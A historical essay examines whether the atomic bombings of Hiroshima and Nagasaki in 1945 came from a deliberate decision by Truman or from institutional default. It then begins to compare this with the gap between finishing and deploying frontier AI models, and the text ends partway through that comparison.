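# Why Powerful Weapons Get Used Once Built, and What That Suggests About Deploying AI

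## How the first atomic bombs came to be used, 1942 to 1945

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. No country has used a nuclear weapon since, where "use" means employing it against an enemy rather than building, testing or threatening to use it. The first test had taken place only three weeks before Hiroshima. Because the bomb was used so soon after it was finished, it is a natural case for studying whether powerful inventions go into service because somebody decides that they should or because nobody stops them. Companies that develop artificial intelligence face a roughly similar choice each time they finish a more capable model. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) examined the history with AI and other new technologies in mind, but cautioned that these are not weapons and that their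 builders are not on the brink of total war.

### The weapon and what it cost

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei. A neutron that strikes a uranium-235 nucleus splits it in two, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. This chain reaction dies out if there is less than a certain amount of material, called the critical mass, because too many neutrons escape. A bomb has to bring more than the critical mass together very fast.

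An atomic bomb could be made from either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers had to separate it by slow physical methods on an enormous scale. Plutonium does not occur in nature, so the American project made it from ordinary uranium in reactors. In *Atomic Fission Bombs*, Groves (1945), the general who ran the project, described two bomb designs to the Secretary of War. In the gun type, a short gun inside the bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 into another. In the implosion type, high explosives crush a small ball of plutonium until it is dense enough to explode. Groves saw no need for a full test of the gun type. Implosion was much harder, and in April 1945 his scientists had still not solved all its problems.

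Fear of a German bomb started the American work. The chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in Germany in December 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the chain reaction five years earlier, helped warn President Franklin Roosevelt of the danger in an August 1939 letter signed by Albert Einstein. Roosevelt appointed a committee, but not much happened for three years. In July 1941 British scientists wrote a report on how to make a bomb. The head of the American committee filed his copy and didn't show it to his own scientists until Mark Oliphant, an Australian on the British project, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. The British estimated that a plant making ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million. By Ord's calculation, the American plants for the uranium bomb cost more than forty times that.

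In June 1942 Roosevelt's advisers recommended greatly expanding the atomic bomb programme, with the Army doing the construction. In September Groves took charge of the programme, known as the Manhattan Project. Much of its cost came from pursuing several methods of producing bomb material at once. That December its leaders went ahead with three major plants because they assumed at least one method would fail. None failed, but none worked well enough for them to safely drop the others.

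Groves reported that the project had spent $1.493 billion by the end of March 1945 and would reach about $1.95 billion by the end of June. Ord uses monthly figures published in 1962 and puts the total slightly lower, at $1.83 billion to the end of August, including what the Army Air Forces spent on bombers and crews. Officials at the time said $2 billion, which became the usual figure. Ord's total is about $30 billion in 2016 money. This was still modest for a country fighting a world war, equal to about nine days of war spending. Four-fifths of the money went to the production sites at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, and only 4 per cent to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapon. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944.

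### Who could decide what

Roosevelt started and funded the project, and he confined policy decisions to a handful of advisers. One of them, the science administrator Vannevar Bush, told the scientists to build the bomb and leave policy alone. When Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, final authority passed to Harry Truman. Truman could have called off the bombing at any time, but the historian Malloy (2009) points out in *Four Days in May* that he never signed an order to begin it.

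Under the president, the most important civilian was Henry Stimson, the 77-year-old Secretary of War, whose department contained both the Manhattan Project and the Army Air Forces. He could overrule the soldiers on targets, and did so once. Any order to the bombers had to pass through General George Marshall, the Army Chief of Staff. Groves formally ranked below both men, but he controlled the schedule, the flow of information and much of the drafting, because hardly anyone else knew the whole project.

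James Byrnes held no office in the spring of 1945, but he sat in on atomic policy discussions as Truman's personal representative. He became Secretary of State in July, which gave him strong influence over the surrender terms that the United States offered Japan. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, could give no orders outside his laboratory, but officials relied on him to tell them what the bomb could do. Szilard, by then at the project's laboratory in Chicago, had no say in decisions and could only write to people, while Groves kept him under surveillance.

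Two committees did most of the detailed work. Groves set up the Target Committee, which consisted of air officers and Manhattan Project scientists. It reported to him, and he planned to take its recommendations to Marshall without going through Stimson. Stimson created the Interim Committee in May with Truman's approval. Its members were almost all civilians: Stimson, his assistant George Harrison, Byrnes, Under Secretary of the Navy Ralph Bard, Assistant Secretary of State William Clayton, and the science administrators Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton. It advised Stimson, who took its advice to the president. A Scientific Panel of four physicists, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, advised the Interim Committee.

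Accounts differ on the Interim Committee's purpose. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) quotes an official function that covers wartime controls, publicity, postwar research and legislation, but not the use of the bomb. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb*, the committee was charged from the start with recommending the proper wartime use of atomic weapons, among other tasks. In practice, it worked on the matters listed in the official function and also made recommendations on using the bomb.

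### The war in the summer of 1945

Japan was losing badly but still fighting. Its navy had practically ceased to exist after the Battle of Leyte Gulf in October 1944. American submarines were cutting the home islands off from food and fuel, and bombers were burning the cities. A single raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed about 100,000 people, and Ord puts Japanese civilian deaths from conventional bombing at 400,000 over the whole war. The air force in the Pacific under General Curtis LeMay planned to destroy every major Japanese city by 1 January 1946.

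None of this made surrender certain. Fighting on Okinawa, the last large island before Japan proper, lasted from April to late June and was as fierce as any in the Pacific. On 18 June Truman met his military chiefs at the White House to review a plan to land on Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands, on 1 November. They gave him a range of casualty estimates, and historians still dispute how much officials inflated the numbers after the war. By early August intelligence officers were reporting so many Japanese troops on Kyushu that some historians think the planners had begun to reconsider the landing.

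The United States publicly demanded unconditional surrender, but several senior officials, including Stimson, thought Japan would give up sooner if it could keep its emperor. In July the Japanese foreign minister asked the Soviet Union to mediate, not knowing that the Soviets had already promised their allies to join the war against Japan. American codebreakers read his cables, which showed that the Japanese government wanted to end the war but could not agree on terms. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of declassified documents, includes many of these intercepts and historians' conflicting interpretations of them.

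### From the first briefing to the surrender

Truman had his first full briefing on the bomb on 25 April, thirteen days after taking office. Stimson brought three pages, mostly on what the weapon might do to the world after the war. Groves brought 23 pages on plants, money and schedules. The historian Wellerstein estimates in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that the meeting lasted at most 45 minutes. Groves expected the first gun-type bomb about 1 August and, if the science went well, an implosion bomb every ten days from late August. He also reported that Germany could no longer use an atomic bomb in this war and that Japan had no prospect of building one. He wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan."

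The Target Committee first met two days later and began with sixteen candidate areas in Japan. *Target Committee Recommendations* (Derry and Ramsey, 1945) summarised for Groves its second round of talks, held in Oppenheimer's office on 10 and 11 May. On 28 May the members settled on Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata, with the centre of each city as the aiming point. Stimson sent for Groves on 30 May, insisted on seeing the recommendations and refused to have Kyoto, the old capital, on the list. On 24 July he was still urging Truman to spare the city. Nagasaki was added to the list late that month.

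On 31 May the Interim Committee met with its Scientific Panel, Marshall and Groves. They spent most of the morning on the postwar world and what to tell the Soviets. A demonstration, which would show the Japanese the bomb without killing anyone, came up informally over lunch. The Department of Energy credits Lawrence with the suggestion and lists the objections: the bomb might be a dud, the Japanese might move American prisoners into the area or shoot down the plane, and the shock of surprise might be lost. By the end of the afternoon the group generally agreed to give no warning and to target a war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses. Marshall had told Stimson two days earlier that he favoured a purely military target first, but he had left before that discussion.

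The next day the committee heard from executives of the companies that ran or supplied the plants, and then formally recommended that the United States use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Stimson reported the recommendation to Truman on 6 June, twelve days before the White House meeting about the invasion. They also agreed that Truman would stall if the Soviets asked about atomic weapons at the coming summit.

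Objections arrived over the following weeks. In a report to Stimson dated 12 June, a group of Chicago scientists under James Franck, with Szilard as a main contributor, opposed a surprise attack and proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that an attack without a demonstration would start an arms race and spoil the chance of international control. The Scientific Panel answered within days that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and on 21 June the Interim Committee confirmed its earlier advice. Bard broke with his colleagues on 27 June and asked for a preliminary warning to Japan. On 17 July Szilard tried again with a petition that some seventy project scientists signed. They asked Truman to publish detailed surrender terms before using the bomb and to weigh the danger of an arms race. Truman had already left for Europe and never saw the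 petition.

The implosion bomb worked when it was tested in the New Mexico desert on 16 July, in a test code-named Trinity. Groves first estimated that the explosion was equivalent to 15,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT, which he called conservative and which was several times what he had predicted in April. His full account reached Truman on 21 July at Potsdam, near Berlin, where the president was meeting Stalin and Churchill. Stimson recorded in his diary that the account gave Truman "an entirely new feeling of confidence."

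On 25 July General Thomas Handy, standing in for Marshall in Washington, signed the bombing order, which Groves had drafted and Stimson had approved. It listed Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata and Nagasaki as targets, and it covered later bombs as well as the first. The next day, in the Potsdam Declaration, the United States, Britain and China demanded the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces and threatened "prompt and utter destruction" otherwise. The declaration did not mention a new weapon or the emperor's future. The Japanese prime minister apparently told reporters that his government would ignore it.

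Bad weather then delayed the first mission. *The Hiroshima and Nagasaki Bombings and the Nuclear Danger Today* (Kimball, 2020) gives the local times of the two attacks as 8:15 a.m. on 6 August and 11:02 a.m. on 9 August. The Hiroshima bomb, the untested gun type, exploded with the force of roughly 13,000 to 15,000 tons of TNT. On 8 August, the Soviet Union declared war on Japan, and its army was soon advancing quickly through Japanese-held Manchuria. The next day, the crew carrying the plutonium bomb had to give up on Kokura, their first choice, and bombed Nagasaki instead, with a force of about 21,000 tons of TNT.

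On 10 August Japan offered to surrender if the emperor could keep his prerogatives. The same day, Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing. A third bomb was about a week from being ready. The American reply neither accepted nor rejected the Japanese condition outright. The Japanese cabinet split over the reply, and on 14 August Emperor Hirohito told his ministers to accept. That night, army officers tried and failed to seize the palace and the recording of his announcement. Hirohito's broadcast went out on 15 August, and Japanese representatives signed the surrender on 2 September. Historians still disagree about whether the bombs or the Soviet attack did more to bring about the surrender.

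Nobody knows how many people the two bombs killed. Wellerstein (2020), in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, finds that published figures cluster around two totals. American military and government investigators in the 1940s estimated about 70,000 dead in Hiroshima and 40,000 in Nagasaki, or 110,000 together. Japanese and international scientists who redid the count in the 1970s estimated about 140,000 and 70,000, or 210,000. Almost all of these estimates include deaths over several months, so the gap comes mainly from uncertainty about how many people were in the cities when the bombs fell. The 1970s scientists added Korean forced labourers, commuters and others whom the wartime statistics missed. Stafford Warren, who led the Manhattan Project's count, told Congress that he had no figure that was "more than a guess." Wellerstein sees no good reason to choose a number between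 the two totals, and advises anyone who cites a figure to say who produced it.

### The question missing from the papers

American officials argued for months about how, where and when to use the bomb. They debated which cities to hit, whether to spare Kyoto, whether to warn the Japanese or stage a demonstration, what to tell Stalin, and whether to make a promise about the emperor first. Malloy finds no evidence that any high-level American authority ever considered whether to use the bomb at all. Arthur Compton, who sat on the Scientific Panel, recalled that its use had seemed "a foregone conclusion" from the beginning. Even the dissenters mostly argued about the conditions for using it. Bard wanted a warning, and Szilard's petition did not reject military use outright.

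The surviving papers have gaps, so some caution is needed. The Truman Library's *The Decision to Drop the Atomic Bomb* lists notes for eight Interim Committee meetings, but those for the crucial afternoon of 31 May are terse, and the lunch before it was informal. The minutes of the 18 June meeting at the White House break off at "certain other matters", which probably included the bomb. Somebody may have asked the question in an unrecorded conversation, but the orders that followed show no sign of it. Groves said in an interview of about 1963 that people who expected to find a formal paper in which the president directed the bombing misunderstood how the project worked.

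Historians' explanations range from Truman choosing to use the bomb to his merely letting existing plans proceed. Wellerstein's recent account goes further. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), a summary of his book of the same name by Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, says Truman took no part in the decision. Stimson called the bomb "the most terrible weapon ever known in human history", yet it was used on two cities less than four weeks after its first test. The puzzle is how this could happen with so much discussion of the details and so little sign that anyone in authority had asked whether to use it.

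## Decision and default: what historians say happened in 1945

Many historians now doubt that Truman ever decided to use the atomic bomb. Historians have argued about the bombings since the 1940s, and for a long time the main question was why he decided to use it.

A decision requires someone to compare options and pick one, while a default is what happens if nobody intervenes. Either could have led to Hiroshima, so historians have to look at what happened before 6 August. If Truman made a decision, there should be some trace of him, or somebody acting for him, weighing whether to use the bomb. At the very least, the plan should have had a point at which it would stop unless he approved it. If use was the default, the plan could have gone ahead without him. Officials' later statements are weaker evidence, because by then they had critics to answer.

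Some cases fall between decision and default. The political scientist Warner Schilling titled an article on the hydrogen bomb "How to Decide without Actually Choosing." He thought presidents tend to make the smallest decision they can, to keep the most alternatives open. In *The Burden of the Bomb*, Lauder used Schilling's title to describe Truman's assent to the list of target cities.

Truman did make ordinary decisions that summer, and the historian Robert Maddox describes one in American Heritage's *The Biggest Decision*. On 17 June, Truman wrote in his diary that he had to choose between invading Japan and relying on bombing and blockade. He called it "my hardest decision to date" and meant to make it once he had all the facts. At a White House meeting the next day, he listened to his chiefs and told them to go ahead with the landing on Kyushu. Historians have found no comparable diary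 entry on whether to use the atomic bomb.

The nearest thing to a written go-ahead from Truman is a note he scrawled on the back of a memo from Stimson dated 30 July: "Release when ready but not sooner than August 2." David McCullough, in his 1992 biography of Truman, took this for the final go-ahead. But as Not Even Past points out, Stimson was asking about a press statement, which the White House would release after the first bomb fell. Historians also disagree about Truman's part in the bombing order of 25 July. Malloy thinks officials "almost certainly discussed" it with him. In an interview with Thomas (2026), *Q&A*, Wellerstein said he had seen no evidence from the time that Truman saw the order. He suspects that historians have filled the gaps in the documents with what makes sense in retrospect.

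### Ending the war at the least cost in lives

The traditional account comes from an article Stimson published in Harper's Magazine in February 1947. According to History News Network, Conant suggested the article to quell growing doubts about the bombings. It also reports that McGeorge Bundy, the son of Stimson's assistant, wrote most of the article and that Groves was among the officials who edited it. Time's *Least Abhorrent Choice*, a report on the article titled with a phrase of Stimson's, described Stimson, rather than Truman, as the man most responsible.

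Wellerstein (2013), in *The Decision to Use the Bomb*, broke the argument into steps: Japan would not surrender on acceptable terms without an invasion or the bomb; the bomb would kill fewer Americans and Japanese than an invasion; Truman chose it for that reason; and it worked, as the emperor acknowledged when he announced the surrender.

Maddox gives the best evidence for the first two steps. On 18 June Marshall told Truman to expect no more than 31,000 dead, wounded and missing in the first thirty days on Kyushu, assuming about 350,000 Japanese defenders. By the time the first bomb fell, intercepted military messages pointed to 560,000 troops in southern Kyushu alone, and the real number was closer to 900,000. The diplomatic cables did not show a government about to give up, either. On 17 July the foreign minister told his ambassador in Moscow that Japan was not asking the Soviets to mediate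 "anything like unconditional surrender." Richard Frank later made a book-length case from the same kinds of intercepts in *Downfall* (1999).

Newman (2003), in *Moral Judgments and Wars of the Twentieth Century*, also counted the people Japan was still killing elsewhere in Asia. He cited a conservative estimate that the Japanese Empire caused twenty million deaths, mostly of other Asians, and accused both sides of the American debate of counting only American or Japanese lives. In his view, critics of the bomb leave out the people who would have died elsewhere in Asia with every week of delay.

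This is good evidence that American leaders had reasons to use the bomb, but much weaker evidence that they compared it with anything else. Wellerstein found no sign that anyone told Truman how many people would die with the bomb and how many without it. The planners were preparing to invade in November and to drop as many atomic bombs as necessary in the meantime, rather than treating the two as alternatives.

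The casualty figures are a problem for the traditional account. Truman later said that the bomb had saved half a million American lives. The historian Barton Bernstein reviewed the wartime estimates and found that the highest was 46,000 deaths. Maddox replies that Truman never saw the low estimates. Planners had projected 193,500 casualties, including about 40,000 dead, for the landings on Kyushu and the main island of Honshu, and senior officers removed the figure before the White House meeting. This answers the charge that Truman knew the toll would be low, but it also means he lacked the numbers for the comparison he supposedly made.

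Although Stimson (1947) titled his article *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, he wrote in it that from 1941 to 1945 he never heard the president or any other responsible official suggest "that atomic energy should not be used in the war." Bundy, who wrote much of the article, conceded in a 1988 book that Stimson had overstated how far the administration considered other options.

### Impressing the Soviet Union

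In *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965), Gar Alperovitz argued that Truman's government used the bomb mainly to gain power over the Soviet Union. Historians call this the revisionist account. Revisionists argue that Japan was already beaten, that American intelligence knew this, and that the Japanese were looking for a way to surrender. They conclude that military need cannot explain the bombing, and that the best remaining explanation is that Truman and Byrnes wanted to make the Soviets easier to deal with in Europe and Asia.

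There is real evidence for the revisionist case. Byrnes thought the bomb would help him in negotiations, and Groves said that within about two weeks of taking over the project he regarded Russia as the enemy. After Stalin promised at Potsdam to attack Japan in August, Truman wrote in his diary, "Fini Japs when that comes about." On 18 July he predicted that Japan would "fold before Russia comes in" once the bomb appeared over its homeland. Peter Kuznick, who defends a version of the revisionist case, lists alternatives Truman did not try before using the bomb: promising to keep the emperor, letting Stalin sign the Potsdam Declaration, or announcing the weapon and, if necessary, demonstrating it.

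But Truman had gone to Potsdam partly to make sure that the Soviets would join the war. Also on 18 July, he told his wife, "I've gotten what I came for", and that the war would now end a year sooner. J. Samuel Walker, in *The Decision to Use the Bomb* (1990), a survey of the scholarship, judged Truman's notes and letters inconclusive. Most historians who tested Alperovitz's thesis in the 1970s reached a view close to Bernstein's, that leaders used the bomb chiefly to end the war and regarded any diplomatic gain as "a bonus." By 1990, Walker wrote, no scholar of the subject accepted Alperovitz's argument in its pure form, though nearly all agreed that the bomb's political value was part of the discussions.

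The revisionist account depends even more than the traditionalist one on Truman having made a deliberate decision. Revisionists argue that he knew he could end the war without the bomb and used it anyway, for another purpose. Alperovitz therefore emphasized reports that senior men, including Dwight Eisenhower, had told Truman the bomb was unnecessary. If those reports are accurate, someone presented Truman with the option of not using it.

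Eisenhower's later account of protesting to Stimson conflicts with the dates. He remembered doing so at his Frankfurt headquarters on the evening when news of the Trinity test arrived, but Maddox points out that Stimson was at Potsdam that day. The two men met briefly in Berlin on 20 July and again in Frankfurt on 27 July, after the bombing order had gone out. An aide's notes on the Frankfurt meeting mention atomic bombs but no protest. Stimson then flew home, and he could not have told Truman in person about any objection before Hiroshima.

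### Firebombing and hatred of the Japanese

Two other explanations concern what Americans had come to find acceptable by 1945. The first starts with incendiary bombing. American airmen favoured precision strikes on factories at the start of the war, but by the end they were burning whole cities. At the Target Committee's first meeting, on 27 April, members heard that Tokyo was already "practically rubble," and that the air force was "systematically bombing out" Japanese cities and probably would not save any for the Manhattan Project.

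Historians of the air war have treated Hiroshima as one more step in the bombing campaign. Michael Sherry traced the whole campaign, atomic and conventional, to "a slow accretion of large fears, thoughtless assumptions, and incremental decisions." Richard Overy's *Rain of Ruin*, reviewed by Mahoney (2025) in *#BookReview*, covers Tokyo and Hiroshima in a single volume. Walker told Kelly (2016) that for Truman the weapon was "just a bigger bomb", doing with one aircraft what fleets of 300 or more had been doing for months.

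Stimson, however, told the Interim Committee on 31 May that the bomb was "a revolutionary change in the relations of man to the universe." The firebombing also still bothered him. An assistant had promised him only precision bombing in Japan, and on 1 June he asked General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, why the newspapers were describing something very different in Tokyo. Arnold answered that Japanese industry was spread among small shops near workers' houses, so nobody could destroy it without killing more civilians than in Europe. Stimson seems to have let the matter rest, except in the case of Kyoto. The precedent of firebombing explains why the prospect of mass civilian deaths no longer stopped a plan, but not why leaders who thought the bomb was entirely new did not discuss whether to use it.

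The other explanation is racial hatred. In *War without Mercy* (1986), John Dower collected American wartime images of the Japanese, which showed them as either apelike and contemptible or fanatical supermen. Ronald Takaki, in *Hiroshima* (1995), is one of the historians who linked anti-Japanese feeling to the bombing. Evidence of that feeling is easy to find in the documents of the time. Truman's diary for 25 July calls the Japanese "savages, ruthless, merciless and fanatic", and an intelligence sheet on Kyoto describes its wooden houses as those of a "typical Jap city."

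Yet the Allies had burned German cities as well, and the bomb project began because of Germany. Truman wrote those words while explaining why the United States must not drop the bomb on Kyoto or Tokyo. Dower said little about the bomb. Walker's more modest reading is that both images of the Japanese discouraged people from thinking openly about the morality of using the bomb, and that seems right to me as far as the evidence goes. If so, hatred, much like the firebombing, made people less likely to raise the question.

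### Use taken for granted

According to Martin Sherwin's *A World Destroyed* (1975), senior officials put off deciding how they would use the bomb, but from the beginning of the Manhattan Project they never seriously questioned that they would use it if it worked. Bernstein argued that Truman inherited this assumption from Roosevelt and saw no compelling reason to revisit it. The work didn't need Truman's approval at each step, and he let it continue.

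Several people who were there described the bomb's use as a default. William Clayton of the Interim Committee, quoted in The Common Reader's *Who decided to drop the bomb*, could not remember anyone voting on it or seriously discussing it in any meeting. He thought they had accepted it as "settled policy." Groves wrote that Truman's decision was "one of non-interference", meaning that Truman chose not to upset existing plans. He also said, "Truman did not so much say 'yes' as not say 'no.'" In 1963 he compared the president to "a little boy on a toboggan." Groves made these remarks long afterwards and liked to be at the centre of the story, and Wellerstein warns that his memories are "self-justifying to a fault." But Stimson and Clayton had no obvious reason to agree with him on this point.

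Truman did disagree. In December 1945 he told a dinner of journalists that he had made a terrible decision at Potsdam, and in 1948 he wrote to his sister that he had ordered the bombings on the way home from there, but the order had gone out a week before he sailed. His strongest claim came in his 1955 memoirs, and it covered only the final decision on "where and when" to use the bomb. He added that he had never doubted that it should be used.

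Historians who hold some form of the default account interpret it differently. Bernstein examined five alternatives (waiting for the Soviets, demonstrating the bomb, softening the surrender terms, following up Japanese peace feelers, and continuing with conventional weapons alone) and concluded that each looked riskier or less attractive to American leaders than the bomb did. In *Five Days in August* (2007), Michael Gordin argued that many planners thought of the bomb as a special but still usable weapon, and that it gained its unique status in large part because Japan surrendered so soon afterwards. Walker told Kelly that there had been "no real deliberation" and, a moment later, that using the bomb was "an easy and obvious decision." The two remarks are consistent because he uses "decision" loosely, to mean going along with a course that nobody opposed.

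Alperovitz objected that Truman had plenty of room to change course because Japan's situation had changed since Roosevelt's death. Kuznick accepts that stopping the bomb would have taken bold leadership, but he thinks the talk of momentum has let observers play down Truman's responsibility for not providing it. Both points are fair and consistent with the default account, which is only that Truman did not use the room he had. Maddox comes close to conceding this when he writes that, after Japan rejected the Potsdam Declaration, "Truman permitted the plans for using the bombs to go forward."

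### How Stimson saved Kyoto

Someone did intervene once before Hiroshima, over the choice of Kyoto as a target. Kyoto was second on the target list at the end of April and first by the middle of May. It had more than a million people, many wooden houses and a new factory that could make an estimated 400 aircraft engines a month. The Target Committee also liked that it was an intellectual centre, whose people would be "better able to appreciate the significance of the weapon." Planners drew a map with a circle around a railway roundhouse, extending a mile and a half in every direction. On 15 May the air force received instructions not to bomb Kyoto, Hiroshima or Niigata, so that the new weapon would have intact cities to destroy. Wellerstein tells the story on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, drawing on the planners' papers.

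On the morning of 30 May Stimson asked Groves about the targets. Groves later recalled that Stimson called himself "the kingpin" on this matter and said nobody would overrule him. When Stimson heard the list he said, "I don't want Kyoto bombed." He gave many reasons, including its history as the old capital and a centre of Japanese culture. Two days later he told Arnold that the air force must not bomb Kyoto without his permission.

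On 6 June Stimson told Truman that the air force's bombing of Japan worried him. He did not want the United States to get a reputation for "outdoing Hitler in atrocities," and he feared that by the time the atomic bomb was ready, too little would be left standing to give it "a fair background to show its strength." Truman laughed and said he understood.

Kyoto was a richer target than most of the others, and Groves went back to Stimson several times, hoping he would give way. His staff were still compiling data on the city's factories on 2 July. At Potsdam on 24 July, Stimson again argued to Truman that bombing Kyoto would be a "wanton act" and might leave the Japanese so bitter that they would side with the Russians rather than the Americans after the war. Stimson recorded that Truman agreed "with the utmost emphasis." The order issued the next day left Kyoto off. Around 1963 Groves said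 that Kyoto ought to put up a statue of Stimson, but he still regarded the episode as interference.

It is unclear why Stimson cared so much about sparing Kyoto. Popular accounts say he had honeymooned there, a claim Wellerstein (2023) corrects in *Henry Stimson didn't go to Kyoto on his honeymoon*. Historians have suggested guilt over the firebombing, concern for relations with postwar Japan, and respect for the city's culture, without much evidence to choose between them. Stimson, the civilian head of the War Department, took eight weeks and at least two conversations with the president to get Kyoto removed from the target list, and the other cities on it remained targets.

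### What Truman thought he had agreed to

Truman wrote about the same conversation in his diary on 25 July. He had told Stimson to use the bomb so that "soldiers and sailors are the target and not women and children." He wrote that they could not drop it on the old capital or the new one, that "the target will be a purely military one", and that Japan would receive a warning first. Every city on the target list was full of civilians, and fewer than one in ten of the casualties at Hiroshima were military.

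Most historians have read this entry as some kind of self-deception, or as an attempt to look better to posterity. Wellerstein takes it literally. In *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), he argues that Truman made only one real choice about the bomb before Hiroshima, to back Stimson on Kyoto, and that Truman misunderstood it. In his account, Stimson exaggerated the contrast between a civilian Kyoto and a military Hiroshima, and Truman came away thinking that Hiroshima was a military base. Wellerstein had written in 2013 that even wondering what Truman thought was "the wrong question to ask," but it became the main question of his book.

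Other evidence supports the same conclusion. According to a Publishers Weekly summary of Wellerstein's argument, Stimson's notes on his briefings never show him telling Truman that the bomb would kill civilians, and a sample announcement that Truman received gave the target as "Nagasaki Naval Base." A telegram that Stimson showed Truman on 24 July may also have misled him about the number of bombs. It said that the first bomb "of tested type" would be ready about 6 August and the second about 24 August, but it left out the uranium bomb, which was not of that type. Truman could easily have read it as promising one bomb in early August and no other for more than two weeks.

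In *A "purely military" target?*, Wellerstein (2018) compared the drafts of Truman's 9 August radio speech. The second draft called Hiroshima "purely a military base" and said that the Americans had not wanted to kill women and children in this first attack. On the morning of 8 August, Stimson showed Truman an aerial photograph of the ruined city. When Truman delivered the speech, he left out "purely" and said that the Americans had wished to avoid killing civilians "insofar as possible."

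On 10 August, Groves reported that the next bomb would be ready ahead of schedule, and Marshall wrote at the bottom of the memo that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President." Atomic bombing now required Truman's approval, whereas before it would have continued unless he objected. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman told the cabinet that afternoon he had halted the bombing because he could not bear the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people and killing "all those kids." Wellerstein interprets the halt as Truman's reaction to discovering what he had let happen, and thinks this shaped his later policy on nuclear weapons.

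The reversal is well documented, but the misunderstanding is harder to establish, and Wellerstein calls his own reading "highly interpretive." If the photograph corrected Truman's misunderstanding on the morning of 8 August, the word "purely" stayed in the speech drafts surprisingly long. By Wellerstein's dating, it was still in the third draft, when someone added the Soviet declaration of war, and in the fifth, when someone added a justification for the bomb that an official had sent on 8 August. However, several people worked on the speech, and Truman may not have read every version. The final text still called Hiroshima "a military base", which he must have known by then was misleading.

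The conversation of 6 June also makes it hard to believe that Truman had no idea the target was a city. Stimson had talked about atrocities from the air and about leaving enough of Japan standing for the bomb to show its strength, and Truman might have inferred the target from that. Perhaps he understood it in June but no longer did in July, when Stimson was stressing how different Kyoto was from the other targets.

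Reviews of Wellerstein's book have been mostly favourable. The historian Eric Ross, in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, called the argument about 1945 original and compelling, and reserved his criticism for the thinner chapters on 1945 to 1950. Lauder thought the case about the target list was strong but was surprised that Wellerstein had not cited Schilling. A friend of Wellerstein's, writing in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Truman Wasn't the Decider* (2025), found that Wellerstein's conclusions fitted the timeline better than the usual story. The book won the 2026 Harry S. Truman Book Award.

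A critic at Nuclear Times disagrees, granting that Truman never gave a single direct order but insisting that he approved the bombing directive. The critic also quotes Truman in 1958 denying even "the slightest" regret. His lack of regret in 1958 is weak evidence of what he knew in July 1945. Approval of the directive would matter, but Malloy and Wellerstein read the gap in the documents on that point differently. The older story also persists. *Truman's impossible atomic calculus* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), a review of James M. Scott's new history *Empire of Ashes*, still describes Truman taking "the fateful decision" a few months into office.

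### Would asking have changed anything?

If Stimson had explicitly asked Truman in June whether to use the bomb at all, Truman would very probably have said yes. He later wrote that he had never doubted it should be used. The Interim Committee had just recommended using it, and Bernstein's five alternatives all looked worse to the people in charge. When a courier told Admiral Chester Nimitz about the bomb early in 1945, Nimitz asked, "Can't we get one sooner?" After the war, fewer than ten per cent of Americans polled said they disapproved of its use.

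There is good evidence that nobody in authority examined whether to use the bomb, but little evidence that examining the question would have saved Hiroshima. If every leader would have approved anyway, a deliberate decision would have had the same result as the default, so Hiroshima alone can't show that the lack of a decision caused anything.

It is unclear exactly what the leaders would have approved. If Wellerstein is right, Truman in July would have been agreeing to bomb a military base, not to destroy a city. Nobody knows what he would have said if he had known the target was a city. A proper discussion might have corrected any misunderstanding just by making someone describe the target to him.

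Asking whether to use the bomb could also have changed the details of its use without changing the decision to use it. Stimson examined one target closely and took it off the list. Truman reconsidered the third bomb and stopped it from being used. These cases aren't a fair sample, because each man was reconsidering something that already troubled him. When the Interim Committee and its scientists reconsidered a demonstration in June, they confirmed their earlier recommendation.

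Nagasaki is the likeliest case of a bombing that might have been prevented if someone had asked Truman whether to go ahead. The order of 25 July had already authorized it, and Truman seems to have had no specific warning that it was coming. Sherwin called the attack indefensible. Maddox answers that officials had always expected to need more than one bomb, because Japanese hard-liners would explain away the first. In an interview with Shermer (2026), *Could World War II Have Ended Without the Atomic Bomb?*, Scott went further and argued that Nagasaki decided the surrender. If asked on 8 August, Truman might have heard such arguments and let the second mission go ahead. But that day he saw the photograph of Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union declared war, which he had expected to finish Japan. The plan did not require anyone to ask him whether either development made a difference, and the second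 bomber took off within hours.

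## Using a weapon and deploying an AI system: what can be compared

Three weeks passed between the Trinity test and the bombing of Hiroshima. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, also have an interval between finishing a model and deploying it. Comparing these intervals makes more sense than comparing a bomb with a computer program. In both, someone has a finished technology that could remain unused, and it goes into use either by decision or by default.

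### From a trained model to a working one

Deploying an AI model means putting it to use outside testing, after it has been trained. In the main phase of training, the model learns patterns from huge amounts of text, images or other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then refine the model, alternating further training with tests until it meets their specifications.

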